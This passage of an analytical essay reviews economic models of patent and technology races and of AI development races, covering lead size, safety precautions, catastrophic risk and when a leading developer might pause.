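| 100% | 8 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

The example has a single step, while Reinganum models research spending as a choice made over time. In her equilibrium, the incumbent spends less than the challenger and gets the patent less than half the time.

Gilbert and Newbery's result also requires that patents can't be sold after the race, as Salant (1982) shows in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. In the example, a challenger who won could sell the patent to the incumbent for any price between 5 and 8, and both would be better off. An incumbent that is bad at research would then buy the patent from a more efficient challenger instead of doing the research itself.

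### When a small lead ends the race

A lead can also discourage the rival so much that it stops trying. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a discovery valuable enough to cover the research costs of one company but not of two. Company A starts a month before company B, both work at the same fixed pace, and each can see what the other is doing. Experience raises the chance of success, so research loses money at first and makes money later.

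Suppose firm A starts a patent race a month before firm B. A will be the first to reach the point where it is worth continuing whatever B does. From then on A will never quit, so B would lose money on average by continuing. B can foresee this on the first day, so it doesn't enter the race, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, because any head start, however small, is enough to keep B out.

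The result holds only if B cannot get ahead of A. It also fails if the prize is large enough to repay both companies, because B then has a reason to stay in the race no matter what A does.

B can leapfrog A if research happens in stages and the time a company takes to complete each one depends on luck. Suppose both are still looking for a workable design. B has less experience, but it may find the design first and become the favourite, and A may then quit. B stays in the race because it hopes to become the favourite, and a good chance of winning as the underdog would not be enough to keep it there.

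Leapfrogging can also happen if companies learn about each other's progress after a delay. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, each company moves one or two steps towards the discovery in each period, and neither knows the other's choice until the period ends. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4. The leader has three steps to go and its rival has four.

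If the leader always took the cheap single step, the rival would take two and draw level. If the leader always took two, the rival would quit, and the leader would have wasted money. In equilibrium the leader takes the single step two thirds of the time, and the rival quits 7/9 of the time (about 78%). The rival therefore catches up about 15% of the time. A rival two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then finishes one cheap step at a time.

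A larger prize makes close competitors race harder and for longer, but it doesn't bring back a rival that is two steps behind. Faster information weakens competition. If companies learn about each other's progress in half the time, a rival drops out when it is only half as far behind, and if they learn immediately, the smallest lead is again decisive.

### Who works harder

In these models, companies either stay in or give up, and they can work at no more than two speeds. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) lets them choose any level of effort. Two companies each have to complete two stages of research, and each learns immediately when the other finishes the first. The cost of a higher rate of success rises faster than the rate itself.

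The table shows one case. The prize is worth 100, a company pays 50p² a year for a yearly success rate of p, and the interest rate is 10%. There are no fixed costs.

| Position | Yearly success rate | Research spending a year | Average time to finish the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the first stage | 0.35 each | 6 each | 2.8 years |
| Leader, on the second stage | 0.47 | 11 | 2.1 years |
| Follower, still on the first stage | 0.25 | 3 | 4 years |
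| Both on the second stage | 0.70 each | 24 each | 1.4 years |

Grossman and Shapiro prove that, in their model, the leader always works harder than the follower and both work hardest when the follower catches up. At that point the leader has more to lose and the follower has more to win, and each also responds to the other's extra effort. Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) likewise finds that the leader makes more effort and that effort rises as the gap closes.

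A company that takes the lead may speed up or slow down. It is closer to the prize, which gives it a reason to hurry, but its rival is less of a threat, which gives it a reason to relax. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the new leader sped up and the rival slowed down. They also found cases in which the leader eased off even though its rival was still racing.

These numbers allow a rough test of how a rival would respond to a pause. Suppose the follower knows that the leader will stop until the follower catches up and then resume. The follower's optimal success rate falls from 0.25 to 0.17 a year, so catching up takes six years on average instead of four. It can save money by working more slowly because the leader cannot finish in the meantime. If the leader dropped out for good, the follower would speed up slightly, to 0.27, because it would expect to have the prize to itself.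 In this model, a pause therefore uses up less of the lead if the rival expects it to be temporary than if it looks permanent.

The leader could also sell its first-stage result to the follower, a form of licensing that Grossman and Shapiro examine. In this case the sale would lower the leader's expected profit by about 23 and raise the follower's by about 25, so they could agree on a price. But total research spending would then rise from 14 a year to 48, because the race would be level again. An AI leader that shared its methods for improving capability would likewise speed up the race.

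Doraszelski finds instead that when past work contributes directly to the chance of discovery, a company with a lot of knowledge can cut its spending, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. The follower may still work less early in the race, but only if knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates. A company works harder in response to a rival's progress if it has a large stock of knowledge itself, and otherwise works less.

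He gives the sequencing of the human genome as an example. After Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project worked much faster and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera started as the underdog but completed a draft in 2000, ahead of the public project.

A follower can also change what it works on. In the two-stage model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more, while the follower is more likely to choose a riskier line of research, which takes the same effort on average but has less predictable results. A company that expects to lose with the usual method risks little by trying an unusual one.

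### Races without a finish line

A patent ends the race, but many industries have no final discovery. Companies in those industries earn money for as long as they stay ahead, and a rival that gives up today can come back next year. Johannes Hörner modelled this kind of perpetual race in 2004. A leader in such a race has a reason to defend its position even after the rival has slowed down, and it may also try to widen the gap to discourage the rival for a time.

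Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) studied how step-by-step competition affects companies that are level, or neck-and-neck. Suppose a company one step ahead earns 10 a year and the one behind earns nothing. Two level companies earn 4 each if competition is gentle and 1 each if it is fierce. Fiercer competition raises the reward for pulling ahead from 6 to 9, so level companies invest more. It also cuts the laggard's reward for catching up from 4 to 1, so laggards invest less. A gap between companies can therefore last longer in a highly competitive industry.

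### What companies and experimental subjects did

Some of the best evidence on real companies comes from the disk drive industry, where makers competed for years to store more data in the same space. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that companies trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's work predicts. The pattern remained after he controlled for technological opportunity, limits on financing and the turnover of companies.

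Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to measure why established companies introduced new products later than entrants. They had strong reasons to get ahead of entrants and could innovate much more cheaply, but new products would take sales from their old ones. This replacement effect explains at least 51% of the difference in timing. Both sides of the old dispute were therefore partly right about this industry, but the replacement effect was stronger.

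Drug research fits the idea of a race less well. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, obtained internal data on individual research programmes from ten major drug companies. After allowing for events that affected all the companies, they found only a weak link between one company's spending and its rivals'. They also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research succeeded. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success should leave less to discover. Cockburn and Henderson think the companies learned from each other. They add that these results do not rule out strategic behaviour, because theory allows for many patterns.

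Laboratory experiments can test the models more directly, because the researcher sets the prize and knows each player's position. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model in *Racing with uncertainty* and found limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than close followers, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found much more support for Fudenberg and colleagues' model. In the experiment, 94 people played 470 races in pairs. Each player started with some points and needed 16 to win a prize of 20. In each round, players could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both bought at least one, each received an extra point, to represent what competitors learn from each other. Some pairs started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points.

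Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. In the longer races, average effort on a scale from zero to two points per round was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. The order was the same in the shorter races. According to the theory, a player two or more points behind should buy nothing, but followers did not give up that readily.

Players also invested more after a round in which both received the extra point. Kassab and Xie think this shows that gains from a rival's research encourage further investment. But players receive the extra point only if both invest, so the result may partly reflect pairs who were already investing heavily.

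They also summarise three other experiments:

- Silipo (2005) let players choose between cooperating and investing independently. Players who started level cooperated more often than those who did not, but they broke off their cooperation as they approached the finish.
- Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) tested endless races, drawing partly on Hörner's model. Players responded less to changes in costs and prizes than perfectly rational players would. A version of the theory in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, fitted their behaviour better.
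- Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that more competition increased investment by level players and reduced it among laggards, as in the example of companies one step apart.

The stakes in Kassab and Xie's experiment were small, with average earnings of about 29 Canadian dollars, including 10 for turning up. The players also knew the rules, the prize and each other's position exactly, while companies in a real technology race know much less.

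### What carries over to AI

Chinese AI developers are about seven months behind American ones but have not dropped out, so preemption does not describe the current race well. They can learn from American AI models, the market is large enough to support several companies, and a follower can still hope to pass the leader, as American companies have repeatedly passed one another. Fudenberg and colleagues' models suggest that each of these conditions would keep a follower in the race.

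A takeoff could change this, because as AI does more of the research, a developer's future progress would depend more on its existing systems. This corresponds to a high γ in Doraszelski's formula. A company with more chips and better AI researchers might then keep its rivals from ever overtaking it. Smaller companies might conclude that the race was over, copy more, or bet on an unusual method.

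The replacement effect helps explain what a pause costs a leader commercially. If no rival will match the leader's current model soon, a better model would mainly take sales from the current one, so delay costs little. If a rival is certain to match it, the leader loses customers by delaying. In the example of the monopolist, the leader's gain from the next invention rises from 2.6 to 8 as the rival's success goes from unlikely to certain. A longer lead therefore makes a pause cost less and leaves more time for it.

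The strength of this effect in AI depends on how much new models add to a company's existing sales. A new model that opens markets the old one could not serve replaces little revenue, so even a comfortable leader has a strong commercial reason to hurry. The forum post *Is AI like disk drives* asks whether the returns to innovation in AI would also lead trailing companies to innovate more.

Leaders in patent races slow down for different reasons than an AI developer that spends its lead on safety. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model with two speeds, a leader slows to the cheaper pace once its rival has quit, because each step then costs less. The AI developer slows down while its rivals are still racing, and it may save no money if it moves the same staff and chips to safety work. Evidence that leaders slow down when they are comfortably ahead is therefore weak evidence that they would do more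 safety research.

Patent races also have no shared danger. The loser at worst wastes its research budget, and the winner's haste harms nobody else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a common risk of catastrophe to a race between AI companies, each of which counts only part of the danger its own speed creates. This risk gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, whoever wins. It can also give a company that is behind a reason to slow down, which the loss of patent profits would not.

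The follower in these models gives up when it expects to spend more than it will earn. A government that sees AI as vital to its security may continue at a loss for years, so a lead that discourages another company may do little to discourage another country.

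## Lead size and safety in models of AI races

In an AI race, unlike a patent race, a careless winner could cause a disaster that harms everyone, so a lead matters for safety as well as profit. Researchers have built formal models of such races since 2013. In some, a leader can be as careful as its lead allows, while in others a lead of several months hardly reduces the pressure to hurry.

### A lead as a safety budget

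*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

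A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here e is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this set-up makes a disaster equally bad for all the teams, whoever causes it.

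Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a developer with a lead of 0.2 could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still be level with a rival that took none.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can do one of two things:

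- It can let the leader win. It then gets 1 − e if the leader's AI is safe, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.
- It can overtake by taking fewer precautions. To do so it needs a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ.

The runner-up holds back as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain it only briefly, saying that winning would not be worth the extra risk to the runner-up.

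With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it holds back and just under 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking and 0.36 from holding back.

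To turn the model's lead into months, suppose that taking every precaution would delay a team by a year:

| Lead | Lead on the model's scale | Chance of avoiding disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of avoiding disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 months | 0.17 | 17% | 42% |
| 7 months | 0.58 | 58% | 100% |
| 12 months | 1 | 100% | 100% |

These figures depend on the assumption that half the precautions remove half the risk. If the easiest precautions removed most of the risk, a short lead would be worth more.

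The leader spends its entire lead on safety, and at enmity 0.4 it can spend more, because the runner-up takes some precautions too. The race ends with the first powerful AI, so the leader has no reason to keep any of its lead, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen's company still has to stay ahead of careless rivals after the handoff.

All teams in the model have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. If an American team led and China were second, how careful the American team could be without losing its lead would therefore depend on how much China minded losing, and talk of American dominance would make China mind more.

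The formula also describes the most careful outcome possible. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, suppose the runner-up takes no precautions even though it expects to lose. The leader then has to reduce its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, and neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams gradually cutting their precautions in response to one another. If the teams start out careful, they stop at a safety level of 0.5, but a leader that expected a reckless rival could still end up at 0.2.

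### More teams and more information

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the expected lead. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. A large μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If μ is 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

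They also compare three states of knowledge. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly raises that chance by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). In both cases, s is capped at 1.

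The table shows the overall chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Teams that know all the capabilities cut corners whenever the best two are close, which happens often. Teams that know only their own cut corners when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Knowing only one's own capabilities is therefore safer than knowing everyone's, except in the last row, where skill counts for little, enmity is low, and the order reverses.

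Knowing who is ahead improves safety when the lead is long and reduces it when the lead is short, a difference the averages do not show. With two teams and μ and enmity both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it has no information about capabilities. If the teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a higher level when its lead is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races, and a lower level in the other three quarters.

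Armstrong and colleagues accept that outsiders can do little about what teams know. They put more hope in merging teams and in reducing enmity through trust, joint projects and common aims.

### Cutting corners one step at a time

Teams in that model choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two teams race over many rounds and can be safe in some and unsafe in others. In each round, a safe team pays a small cost and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances s steps, for example 1.5. The first to finish takes a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that is unsafe in every round has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. If it is unsafe in half the rounds, the probability is half as high.

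Neither team starts ahead, so a team can gain a lead only by cutting corners on safety. A team that stays safe therefore has no lead to offset the disadvantage of being cautious.

In one of their examples the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 steps, so a safe winner earns 100 per round. An unsafe winner needs only two thirds of the time and earns 150 per round. If p is 60%, it keeps this 40% of the time, which makes 60 on average. Leaving out the small payments and costs in each round, one team's earnings are:

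| This team | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Each team gets a higher payoff by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both were safe. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If p were 90%, the payoffs in the bottom row would be 15 and 7.5. Each team would then want to be safe if the other was, which would make it a trust dilemma.

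With these payoffs, teams earn more if all are safe than if all cut corners when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% when s is 1.5. But Han and colleagues study a population of teams that copy whatever earns more, and there safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams cut corners although they would earn more if all were safe. Below 33%, they earn more if all take the risk. The paper's measure of welfare covers only the teams in the race, so a danger to the public would justify caution at a lower probability.

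The result changes little if some teams begin safely and then copy their rival's last move, or if the rival also suffers from the setback. With more teams, the range of risk levels at which they wrongly cut corners extends upwards until no level makes them careful on their own. One unsafe team is enough to win the race, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

If the finish is very far away, the payments in each round matter more than the prize, so safe teams do well, particularly if customers are likely to discover and refuse unsafe products. Han and colleagues find that teams can even be too cautious in this case. So the model's results are most worrying for a race that people expect to end soon.

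### How people behaved when they fell behind

Han later tested a version of this race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The researchers recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. A safe choice advanced the player one step, while an unsafe choice advanced them one and a half steps and earned more in that round. If both players chose safely, each got 1 for the round, and if both chose unsafely, each got 2. If only one chose unsafely, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

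The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had advanced furthest received a prize of 100. Winners and tied players could then lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players with a 90% maximum risk cut corners about as often as players with a 60% maximum, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Players' general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, cut corners more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regression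 estimates both support this one.

The researchers chose the remaining analyses after seeing these results. The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would cut corners. The odds were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that type of regression, the odds were 1.3 times as high among players who had just been safe, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

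Falling behind had a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each additional step of lead reduced a player's odds of cutting corners by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just cut corners, the pattern reversed, and each step of lead was associated with about 20% higher odds of doing so again. This may be partly because players who habitually cut corners tend to get ahead by doing so.

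The experiment therefore weakly supports the idea that a lead makes people more careful, and somewhat better supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the other. The players risked only their own small payments, whereas in most AI race models a disaster also harms the loser.

### Two companies that can see each other stop

In these races, a team that holds back can't make its rival do the same, unless the rival happens to copy it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a race in which one company's stopping can make the other stop too. The two companies advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and neither can restart after stopping. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both companies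 stop, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

A company that is level with its rival wants to continue as long as another month of progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the monthly risk of disaster. Suppose two companies split a market, and another month of progress raises a level company's profits by 2%. The monthly risk starts at zero and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each month of progress, so it reaches 2% at month 20. If one company stops at that point, it knows its rival will see this and also prefer to stop, so neither goes further.

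A company whose rival had never started would stop earlier, at about month 14 in the same example, because it already has most of the market and gains less from each additional month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology always ends up between these two limits if the companies see each other's decisions immediately. If one company stopped at month 10, the other would continue to about month 17 rather than 14, so a long lead makes the leader stop sooner.

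Each company needs to be able to see when its rival stops. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to respond in time. If it travels fast enough, they always stop eventually. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they overshoot the limit by an amount proportional to the average delay.

The outcome of a race also depends on how much the companies trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh model a race so dangerous that each company would prefer to stop at once if the other did, but each may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, the companies always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

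When trust is moderate, faster news about a rival can also backfire, because a company may wait to stop until it sees its rival stop. Once news is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes possible again.

These results don't contradict those of Armstrong and colleagues, who study a different kind of information. In their model, a leader who knows that a rival is close behind is tempted to cut corners, whereas here a leader who knows that a rival has stopped can stop too.

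*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the first to deploy gains a large advantage and everyone would suffer the catastrophe, players race however large the catastrophe is. In that case, making the danger seem bigger would not slow them.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) explain how a company could take part in a race it expects to regret. In their model, each company wants to be first to build AGI and divides limited resources between speed and safety.

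Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. If there is a catastrophe, everyone loses 100. If there isn't, the winner gains 50. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40 on average, but staying out while a rival builds AGI is worth −60. As Dziuda puts it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the companies "may as well participate" and hope to win.

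Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of companies. Below it, reaching AGI has positive value for the company that gets there, and above it companies race even though that value is negative. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer because companies put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that number the effect on safety reverses.

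A company that credibly commits to going more slowly makes its rivals slow down too, according to the University of Chicago article. Gan finds that this happens only if the prize for winning is large enough. In Gan's model, each surviving company keeps some value of its own, and one also wins a commercial prize. If one of three level companies slows a little, its rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With five companies, the prize must be worth more than 15 times what each keeps.

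### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan also tries to measure the pressure to race. In the model, three companies go through a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. The slower this research goes, the more the companies know about safety when they reach each level of capability.

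The pressure is the reduction in danger that would persuade companies to accept another month of delay. Danger here means the cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. If a common rule bound all three companies, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. Racing companies require about 8.3 points, which has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, because a later payoff is worth slightly less.
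- The shared hazard accounts for 0.50 points, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three.
- The contest accounts for 7.5 points, because a company that delays alone is less likely to win the prize.

The results for the whole takeoff differ just as widely:

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
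|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% and the 18 months come from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose to put half of their compute into research. The 7.5 points are therefore the part that discounting and shared hazard don't explain, and nobody has measured them.

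Gan's estimate of the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest before the shared hazard closes 91% of the gap, while removing it afterwards closes 39%. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the scenario starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. The two forces strengthen each other, and the companies would race much more slowly if either one were removed.

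A single company that slowed to the pace of the common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 57%. Its rivals would still put 35% of their compute into capability research.

Gan's three companies start level, and Gan lists visible leads among the things that could change the results. The model's formula for winning the prize can still be used to roughly estimate the effect of a lead. A company seven months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 46% of the time, compared with 33% when all three are level. Each month of delay reduces a level company's expected payoff by 2.5% because it lowers the company's chance of winning the prize. The loss is about 2.4% for a company seven months ahead, and a lead of about two years is needed to halve it.

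### Why the models disagree about leads

The models give very different accounts of how a lead affects the leader:

| Model | No lead | Short lead | Long lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known | No precautions | Precautions in proportion to the lead | Every precaution |
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown | Same precautions whatever the lead | Same | Same |
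| Fudenberg and Koh, rival has stopped | Leader stops at once if both have reached the limit | Leader stops a little before the limit | Leader stops well before the limit |
| Gan's formula | Strong pressure to race | Almost the same pressure at seven months | A quarter of the pressure at three years |

One reason is that the models differ in how much being first matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score wins with certainty, so a leader can use up its lead without risking a loss. In Gan's contest, a head start only improves the odds, so every month of delay lowers the leader's chance of winning. Gan's formula behaves more like theirs if the contest becomes more decisive. If one month of lead multiplied a company's odds against each rival by 2.7, a month's delay would reduce expected payoff by a third for a company level with its rivals, but by only about 0.1% for a company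 seven months ahead. A winner-take-all race is therefore most dangerous when companies are level and least dangerous when one is clearly ahead.

If AI is close to winner-takes-all, the models suggest that American companies will cut corners on safety to compete with each other, because they are nearly level, even though together they are far enough ahead of China to be careful. If it is more like Gan's contest, their seven-month lead would not relieve much of the pressure from China either.

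What a developer gives up for safety also matters. Armstrong and colleagues treat every precaution as a delay. At enmity 1, a seven-month lead covers 58% of full safety if full safety takes a year, and all of it if full safety takes six months. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing, so halving its research share delays a company by only about four months, from 18 to 22. Han and colleagues add that safe developers can earn more during the race if customers avoid unsafe products.

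The assumption about timing matters most when companies are tied. Teams that choose their precautions once can't wait to see what the others do, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is certain when teams know they are tied. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can be tied throughout and still stop, because each can respond when the other stops. Stopping is permanent in their model, but a real company could secretly resume after its rival had stopped, so the rival would need to keep checking.

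A tie can even be an advantage if companies share their research. Selling results to a follower speeds up a patent race, but Gan finds that an AI race slows if all companies immediately publish all their findings about capabilities. No company can then get ahead, and each bears the full danger that its own research adds, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. This ideal would require companies to keep nothing private, and it leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

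## Deciding to slow down without knowing how close rivals are

Formal models usually assume that a leader either knows its lead exactly or knows nothing about its rivals. A real leader has an estimate, which can be off by more than the length of the pause it is considering. American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but if the true lead could be anywhere from three to nine months, a four-month pause might preserve that lead or lose it.

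### What a leader cannot see

A developer sees only the models its rivals have released. A rival may have finished a stronger one months ago and be testing it, or using it in-house to build the next. A government may also run a project in secret, as South Africa did with nuclear weapons. It began pursuing them in 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but other countries did not realise how far it had got, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

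A large AI project is harder to hide completely than a small one because it needs big data centres, but the size of a data centre doesn't show how good its models are. If someone stole the leader's best model, the leader might not find out that it had lost its lead. Algorithmic gains are even harder to foresee, because the rival itself doesn't know when it will find one. Even if the leader knew exactly how advanced a rival was today, it couldn't be sure how advanced that rival would be in four months.

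Public release dates can mislead in both directions, depending on how long each side keeps its models in-house:

true lead = gap between release dates + months the leader held its model − months the rival held its model

Suppose a rival releases a model seven months after the leader released an equally good one:

| Leader held its model for | Rival held its model for | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 9 months |
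| 3 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | 3 months |

The two months that ChinaTalk adds to the American lead roughly correspond to the top row. Release dates would instead overstate that lead if Chinese developers started testing their models for longer than American developers do, or if Beijing told its best developer to stop publishing. A company that compares its own unreleased model with its rivals' released ones also overestimates its lead, by however long the rivals held their models back.

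### A four-month pause with an uncertain lead

Suppose a leader believes that the risk of disaster is 30% if it carries on. A four-month pause would lower the risk to 20% if the leader kept its lead, but a careless rival that overtook it would raise the risk to 50%. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes, the risk with a pause is

20% × (1 − q) + 50% × q = 20% + 30% × q

This is below 30% only if q is less than one third. The pause gains 10 percentage points if it goes well and loses 20 if it goes badly, so it has to go well more than twice as often as badly.

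The break-even chance depends heavily on how careless the rival is:

| Risk of disaster if the rival overtakes | The pause lowers the risk if the chance of this is below |
|---|---|
| 30% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |

Suppose the leader thinks its rival is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 12 months behind. Only a rival 2 months behind would overtake during a 4-month pause, so q is one third and both options carry a 30% risk.

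The average of the three gaps is nearly seven months. A leader that planned around this average would think a four-month pause was safe and expect a risk of 20%. The true risk would be 30%, because the gap could be much shorter than average.

Better information would break the tie. A leader that learned the true gap would carry on if the rival was two months behind and pause otherwise. Its average risk would be (30% + 20% + 20%) / 3, or about 23%. Less reliable information would also help:

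| What the leader learns beforehand | What it should do | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either | 30% |
| Whether the rival is within four months, from a source that is right 80% of the time | Pause if the answer is no | 26% |
| The true gap | Pause if the gap is 6 or 12 months | 23% |

Learning the true gap helps the leader most when the decision whether to pause is a close one. If the leader thought there was only a 5% chance that its rival was two months behind, it would pause anyway, at a risk of 21.5%. Learning the true gap would lower that risk by only one percentage point.

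A leader that can't get better information could choose a shorter pause. If each month of safety work lowers the risk by 2.5 points, a pause of just under two months would cut it to about 25% without letting any of the three possible rivals overtake. That is better than a four-month pause or no pause. If the first months of a pause do the most good, as Carlsmith expects, the short pause looks better still.

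The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **The rival's speed.** If the rival dropped to half speed because it had less to copy, it would need four months to close a two-month gap and would only draw level as the pause ended.
- **The lead that remains.** The example treats a leader that is two months ahead after the pause the same as one that is eight months ahead, although the first has much less time for safety work after the handoff.
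- **The chance to resume early.** A leader could plan to restart as soon as a rival drew level. But if the rival tests its models for three months before release, a model that drew level in the second month would not appear until the fifth, after the pause was over.
- **Errors in the risk estimates.** If the pause lowered the risk to only 22%, the break-even chance would fall to 29%, and with the same three gaps the leader should carry on.

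### When knowing the gap makes a race safer

In the example only the leader learns more, and its rival doesn't react. If both sides learn how close they are, the rival may change its behaviour too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study this by adding luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race. Two states again have different capabilities and give up some performance for safety, but the state with the better performance only has a better chance of winning. Its chance is

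1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

where d is its lead in performance and m is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

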